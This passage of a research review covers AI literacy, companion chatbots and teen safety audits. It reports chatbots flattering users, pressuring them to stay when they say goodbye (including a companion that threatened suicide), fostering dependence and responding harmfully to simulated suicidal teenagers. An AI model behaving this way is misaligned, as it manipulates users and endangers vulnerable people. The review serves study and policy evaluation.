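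Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 adults six factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question, with half of the answers deliberately wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI tools, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The researchers measured literacy by asking participants to rate from 1 to 5 their familiarity with seven terms, including "token", "hallucination" and "transformer". When the chatbot was wrong, people one standard deviation above average in literacy had about 50% higher odds of choosing the correct answer. When the chatbot was right, literacy made no detectable difference.

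The same researchers obtained a less reassuring result in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They told 407 adults in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to a chatbot instructed to argue that the experts were exaggerating, and then decided again. Of those who had first approved the budget, 57% now rejected it.

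Higher literacy, measured with the same seven terms, went with more reliance on the chatbot (β = .176, *p* = .008). With trust and the other measured traits held constant, the underlying tendency to reject the budget was 0.176 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of literacy. For someone with a 57% chance of switching, one more point on the five-point literacy scale would raise the chance to about 66%.

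| | Openness to AI | Factual questions | Flood budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Students, survey panels and some occupations, mostly American | 199 adults | 407 British adults |
| Literacy measure | Quiz of 25 or 17 questions | Self-rated familiarity with seven terms | The same seven terms |
| Task | Say how willing one is to use AI | Find facts with a chatbot that is wrong half the time | Choose between experts' advice and a chatbot's arguments |
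| People with higher literacy were... | Less open to AI | More accurate when the chatbot was wrong | More likely to side with the chatbot |

Both chatbot experiments used the same literacy measure, so the measure can't explain why their results differed. The tasks are a better explanation. Each factual question had four options, so someone could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Literacy predicted choosing the correct option, but it had no detectable link with agreeing with the chatbot's mistakes or with checking its answers elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literate users are better at judging what they read, rather than more likely to check it. That skill is useful when a question has a correct answer. The flood budget task had none, and a quarrel with a flatmate is more like that task than like the factual quiz.

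Since there was no correct answer, siding with the chatbot was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, so literate participants may have been more willing to change their minds after a counterargument from anyone.

The contrast with Longoni's research may be due more to how each team measured literacy. People who rate themselves as familiar with the term "transformer" may be confident rather than knowledgeable, as Yazan and colleagues acknowledge in their flood study. Such self-ratings have some value, since familiarity with web terms predicted people's observed web skills in the older research that the scale comes from. But a quiz would identify people who have heard a term and misunderstand it.

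Openness to AI also differs from reliance on a particular answer, since someone who seldom uses a chatbot may still believe what it tells her. In the risk-card experiment, people who knew least trusted chatbots most, and in the flood study, more literate people rated the chatbot as slightly less honest and unbiased. Both results fit Longoni's finding. Yet the more literate participants in the flood study were also readier to follow the chatbot. Researchers could test how much of this is due to how literacy was measured by giving the same people both a quiz and the self-rating before the flood task.

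### Teenagers who know the companion is artificial

None of these tasks involved comfort or attachment, where the relevant knowledge is often the much simpler fact that the companion isn't a person. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined what teenagers say on Reddit about such relationships and concluded that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

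The researchers started with 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities and kept those with words suggesting attachment, overuse or distress. They then used a language model to identify posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as exams, parents and stated ages. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but the model missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The researchers also used the model to extract quotations and kept only those that matched the original text exactly, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 people.

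Software grouped quotations with similar meanings, leaving 38% of the quotations ungrouped. Two researchers read examples from each group, discarded or merged some of the groups, and arranged the remaining 53 under seven themes. The paper paraphrases the quotations so that nobody can trace the writers through a search engine.

The clearest evidence concerns guilt. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. Another described a character that acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. The examples of grief and distress are less direct because the published excerpts don't record what the users believed about the AI at the time. One user experienced a model update as a character's death, and another had a panic attack on finding the site unavailable.

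Namvarpour and colleagues explain why knowledge might not protect users. A companion chatbot answers the user's own words, refers to a shared past and has a recognisable personality, which together make the relationship feel mutual. A lesson that the companion has no feelings corrects a belief about its personality, but the companion still replies at once and remembers last week's argument with a parent. Some users partly lost the distinction between chats and ordinary life anyway. One sometimes remembered an event and could not decide in which of the two it had happened.

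These accounts support the critics of reminders in one respect, but they can't show whether knowing that a companion is artificial reduces the risk. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 teenagers who keep firmly in mind that the companion is a program feel guilty about neglecting it, compared with 60 of every 1,000 teenagers who don't keep this in mind. The knowledge might then have prevented two thirds of the cases, but the 20 would still post on Reddit, while the other 980 would have little reason to. The keyword search and the instructions for extracting quotations also favoured accounts of dependence and distress. Even so, some posts describe benefits. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

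### What came before problematic use

A survey that questions the same people twice can at least show what came first. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 American adults in August 2024 why they used AI, and a year later whether their use had become a problem. Problematic use here means use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. The questionnaire included questions about preoccupation with AI, lost sleep and hiding one's use from others.

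The survey asked about four motives: escaping stress, social contact, entertainment and practical help. People with stronger motives of any kind reported more problematic use a year later. Those one standard deviation above the average in overall motivation scored about 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale. Emotional use, meaning use to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, accounted for about 60% of this association, while how often people used AI accounted for 18%. Emotional use also accounted for nearly all of the smaller association between practical motives and problematic use. The student who asked for help with a message to her flatmate and ended up talking to the chatbot most nights fits this pattern.

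However, Suh and colleagues asked about emotional use only at the end, in the same survey as problematic use, so they did not observe anyone shift from practical to emotional use. The two measures may also overlap, since the original scale for problematic use covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Few participants had a serious problem. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Those who answered the follow-up were also less likely than those who dropped out to have reported a mental health condition at the start (47% against 74%).

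The study did not include AI literacy as a predictor, so it can't show whether knowing more about AI would have helped. Of the personal characteristics it included, only age had a clear association, with older participants reporting more problems. Loneliness and mental health conditions at the start did not predict problematic use, though the sample was too small to detect modest effects.

Before the follow-up, the study's participants had been randomly assigned either to talk to AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks or to carry on as usual. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use. This is mildly reassuring, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about *d* = 0.54 or larger.

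Questionnaires may also miss what users mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent did not, as a group, score as dependent on existing scales. Participants described dependence as a combination of constant use, a desire for efficiency and handing tasks over to AI, and they worried about losing abilities and feeling inadequate as a result. Emotional use was less prominent. On whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, the 74 gave a median answer of 2 out of 5, compared with 1 for everyone else.

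The scales may be too similar to addiction measures to detect this kind of dependence, or young people may use the word more loosely than clinicians do. Either way, a self-check based on an addiction scale, like the one in the Letters to Strangers guide, could reassure someone who has already noticed a problem. It should include a separate question about how she sees her own use.

### Why these studies cannot show cause

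People chose whether to take part in these studies, and their reasons may be related to the results. In the factual experiment, most people who opened the survey left after learning that they had to install a browser extension that tracked them. Those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with technology or unconcerned about privacy. Reddit users chose to write about their companions, and the young adults came from an internal newsletter for interns and the survey website Prolific.

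When literacy is self-rated, it may appear to increase reliance even if real knowledge has no effect, because confident people may both rate themselves highly and trust their own judgment about when to follow a chatbot. Researchers may also mistake knowledge for a cause of harm when it is a result, since someone who has followed a chatbot's bad advice may read about hallucinations afterwards.

Heavy use also teaches people about AI. In the factual experiment, people who used chatbots more often had higher literacy scores (a correlation of .41, where 1 would be a perfect match) and also trusted chatbots more. Suppose 80 of 100 heavy users know the terms, but only 20 of 100 light users do. Suppose also that 40% of heavy users and 10% of light users have trouble controlling their use, whether or not they know the terms. Of the 100 people who know the terms, 34 would have trouble (32 heavy users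 and 2 light users). Of the 100 who don't, 16 would (8 heavy users and 8 light users). Knowledgeable people would be about twice as likely to have trouble, even though their knowledge didn't cause it.

Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing people who use chatbots equally often. The analysis of the flood experiment adjusted for frequency of use, measured on a seven-point scale, but the analysis of the factual experiment did not. Even a good correction wouldn't account for unmeasured differences, such as patience or an interest in technology. *The Decision to Verify* therefore goes beyond its evidence when it recommends increasing people's literacy in common AI terms. People who know the word "transformer" may choose better answers for reasons other than knowing it, so teaching the word to others might not help them.

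### Knowing how it works and being able to stop

Studies of literacy and studies of problematic use also measure different abilities. Suh and colleagues distinguish reliance, which concerns whether a person is right to accept or reject a system's output, from problematic use, which concerns whether she can regulate her use. A user could be excellent at spotting a chatbot's errors and still be unable to stop using it, while someone who believes everything it says might open it only twice a month.

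One of the Reddit users kept choosing the chatbot over studying for exams they knew were close. Another did well in several hard classes but still thought about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. A lesson about language models would not have given either of them information they needed to stop. Stopping might depend more on how tired or unhappy they were, and on whether the chatbot's replies encouraged them to stay.

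Researchers therefore need to measure self-regulation separately from knowledge. Suh and colleagues left two relevant questions out of their main scale, about distress when AI is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another scale in the survey covered similar topics. Researchers could test self-regulation more directly by asking users to choose a limit, such as no chatbot after midnight, and checking their phone logs for a month to see how often they kept to it. Giving everyone a quiz like Longoni's at the start would show whether those who understood chatbots best were better at keeping to their limits.

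## Experiments on product design and audits of deployed chatbots

Users would need less self-control if chatbots did less to keep them talking, so several research teams have changed the chatbot instead of teaching the user. Their experiments cover three kinds of behaviour that New York and California restrict for minors: seeking a relationship with the user, flattery, and pressure to stay when the user says goodbye. All three affected participants, though mostly modestly. The evidence on how chatbots respond to crises comes from audits, in which testers or software pose as users in distress.

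### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one chatbot that differed in warmth. They used thousands of pairs of friendly and formal replies to derive a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download. The vector is a set of numbers that represents the difference between the two styles inside the model. Adding it while the model composes a reply makes the reply warmer, and subtracting it makes the reply colder. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and described experiences they had never had. Participants could not easily talk the chatbot out of its style, whereas users often can when the style depends on written instructions.

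Between April and June 2025, about 2,000 British adults talked to one version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The experiment randomised the version, the topic (personal matters or government policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version were on average 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to findings in addiction research that people can keep wanting something they like less and less. A month with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on average emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

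The researchers also examined each participant's ratings over time. They assigned a "dependency profile" to anyone whose liking for the chatbot fell over the month while their sadness at the end of conversations rose. This described 23% of participants. To compare the groups they used the number needed to harm, which is the number of people exposed to something for each additional person harmed:

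number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

There was one extra case of the profile for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. This is a difference in risk of 4.3 percentage points, or about 43 extra cases among 1,000 users. Combined with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this difference implies that about 207 of 1,000 people would have the profile with a cold version and about 250 with a warm one.

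The number fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot to people who discussed policy with a cold one. That is about 91 extra cases per 1,000 users, a rise from roughly 178 to 269.

The word "dependency" makes these results sound worse than they are. The profile depends only on the direction of change, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed. The researchers did not check whether participants needed the chatbot to cope. The evidence for the figure of 23 is borderline, because it comes from a one-sided test for an increase in risk (*p* = .025), and a two-sided test would give about .05. The evidence for the combined result is stronger (*p* = .002). The researchers deliberately made the cold versions colder than the original model, so the figures do not show what would happen if a company merely stopped making its chatbot warmer.

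In the researchers' checks, which covered a slightly wider range of settings than the trial, the model's sycophancy score also rose with warmth, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Some of the effect of relationship-seeking may therefore come from the model agreeing with users.

The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, more than the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was more than halfway to that moderate level of warmth. A rule aimed only at extravagant declarations of love would therefore miss the level of warmth that seems to produce the most attachment.

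### Flattery in one conversation and over three weeks

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a flattering chatbot with one adjusted to flatter less, which the experiment on warning labels did not do. In the study, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with one of the two chatbots. On seven-point scales, those who used the flattering one rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

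Judging from the confidence intervals, these effects are roughly *d* = 0.6 and −0.25. No label changed either outcome by as much as 0.1. Changing the chatbot therefore seems to have several times the effect of warning people about it, although the two were tested in separate experiments. The less flattering chatbot also raised the other person's point of view more often, so part of the difference may come from good advice, not just the absence of flattery.

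Ordinary products also flattered people. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models available in 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models replied that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. Their successors may behave differently.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines how flattering chatbots affect people's other relationships. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, most of which compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side.

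In the first study, people said they valued emotional support from someone close to them much more than support from an AI. In the second, a flattering chatbot made people feel more supported than a neutral one did, but no better informed. In the third, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then imagined taking it to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

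The fourth study lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. The table compares the flattering and neutral groups.

| Outcome after flattery, compared with the neutral chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19) |
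| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference (*d* = −0.03) |

By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to their friends and family. They saw other people as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less. The researchers argue that an AI which understands without effort makes human company seem worse by comparison. Their data fit this explanation, since the flattering group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew. But the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and the difference was less than a fifth of a point. A longer study could test whether it grows over a year or disappears.

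Another study of 1,099 people found that one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' result, unless people can feel more justified without thinking worse of the other person.

In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Letting users pick their chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery, and a company that removes flattery risks losing customers to competitors that keep it.

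### Chatbots that object when users leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often companion apps pressure users who say goodbye, and whether the pressure works. In the audit, GPT-4o played a user in 200 short conversations with each of six companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said it was leaving, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

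Five of the apps responded manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints of a secret worth staying for, and a character grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for well-being and never responded this way, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

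Real users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations that the researchers examined from Flourish, Cleverbot (an older chatbot) and an earlier study. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest, so the users who talk most may be the most exposed to these replies.

In May 2025 the team tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. On average, they stayed for 16 seconds after a polite goodbye, 98 seconds after a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, and 42 seconds after a plea not to abandon it. All five tactics prolonged the conversation. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages after the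 other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the effects. Among those in a sample who replied again, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

A second experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not require an established bond. In a third, people who read an exchange with a needy or coercive reply were more likely to say they would abandon the app, but the hint did not have this effect. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop needy and coercive replies but keep the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

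These delays are short, and participants were leaving because the experiment told them to, not because they needed to sleep. It is not known whether the same tactics lead to dependence over months. Longer relationships can involve worse tactics. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their conversations. Companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need care themselves. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small and too self-selected to show how often this happens.

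### Suicidal users and current chatbots

The broadest recent audit is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* by Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom are from Singapore's media and technology regulator. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each and annotated them between May and July 2026. A language model played six characters who had thoughts of suicide or had begun to plan it, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless, taking the place of professional care or helping with a suicide plan.

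| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (PipQueak 2), "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI (PipQueak 2), "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI (PipQueak 2), "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two safest models produced at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. With the teenage characters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general-purpose chatbots 4.2.

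The audit's use of GPT-5.4 as the judge is a weakness. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the paper reports no check of GPT-5.4's verdicts against theirs. GPT-5.4 might also score other OpenAI models too favourably, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the gaps are very large and another company's model had the best result.

These results complicate the dispute over whether the law should treat companion apps separately. The companion apps did much worse than most general-purpose chatbots, which supports special rules for them. But Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, did about as badly, so a law limited to companion apps could miss one of the most dangerous products in the test.

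Chatbots are better at detecting a crisis than at responding well to it. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still usually behaved harmfully. *DistressBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with better-behaved models. It tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. Models that had fully recognised the crisis still left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3% of cases. The rate for the best model was 15.9%. Most of the incomplete replies did offer some route to help but often lacked detail.

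Simulated users may also be more explicit than real ones. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) instead analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations. When users were vulnerable, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika asked questions and kept them company. Replika's approach may well feel kinder, but companion apps in the Singapore audit responded warmly and very rarely referred users to crisis services.

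### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental health support, although they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide. It found that the chatbots often responded appropriately to single messages, but that their safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. Meta replied that the test predated important updates, according to Education Week (2025). Companies can nearly always make this objection because they update their products faster than outsiders can test them.

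The charity's new research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, has since tested one such update: ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. For the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent the same prompts from teenage accounts in the weeks before and after the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral.

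| Share of replies to those 201 prompts | July to mid-August 2026 | Late August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies and could be due to chance. The drop in replies that named a hotline is more worrying, especially on depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. Reviewers judged much of the advice to be sound. But nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question before the launch, often to check whether the teenager was safe, and only 13% did afterwards.

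Alerts to parents failed more clearly. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour without triggering any alerts. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours first, but some of the test accounts had been linked that long. The institute had found that similar disclosures in mental health apps made for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, so better performance is possible. However, Wysa, which is also built for mental health, failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies in Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, also from 2026.

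The institute discloses in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it takes money from makers of some of the products it tests, though it says these companies have no control over its results. It also did not measure agreement among its testers.

OpenAI has released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Outsiders could judge a company's safeguards only if the company published how many crises the safeguards missed, for a named version of the model, and let someone outside the company check a sample.

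### What a test of the laws would need

The experiments provide direct evidence for legal limits on flattery and manipulative farewells, but much less for limits on memory. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations seemed slightly more like a friend but was no more engaging or likeable than one that forgot them. In the three-week flattery study, people felt better understood over time even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Memory might matter more in a relationship that lasts for years. All these experiments enrolled adults, whereas most of the design limits protect minors, who could be more susceptible or quicker to get bored.

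No published study appears to have compared chatbots, or the people who use them, before and after any of these laws took effect. The test of ChatGPT for Teens made a before-and-after comparison, but of a product launch, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. The testers worked in the San Francisco area, where California's referral requirement was already in force. When a prompt on suicide or self-harm called for a referral, 12% of replies gave no crisis or medical resource, both before and after the launch. The share might have been higher without the law, so this result doesn't show that the law failed.

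New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and offers a chance to do better. Testers could send the same messages from teenagers' accounts in New York and in Pennsylvania, once in December and once in February. Suppose the share of flattering replies falls from 60% to 30% in New York and from 60% to 50% in Pennsylvania. The change in Pennsylvania stands for what would have happened anyway, so:

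effect of the law = (30 − 60) − (50 − 60) = −20 percentage points

If a company changed its chatbot in every state at once, this calculation would show no effect even though the law had caused the change. Testers would then need a comparison with a country where the company had left the chatbot alone. They would also have to survey teenagers in both places, since a less flattering chatbot is only useful if teenagers are better off, and some might switch to a worse one. Testers must take the December measurements on time, because companies replace their models and the old ones can't be tested later.
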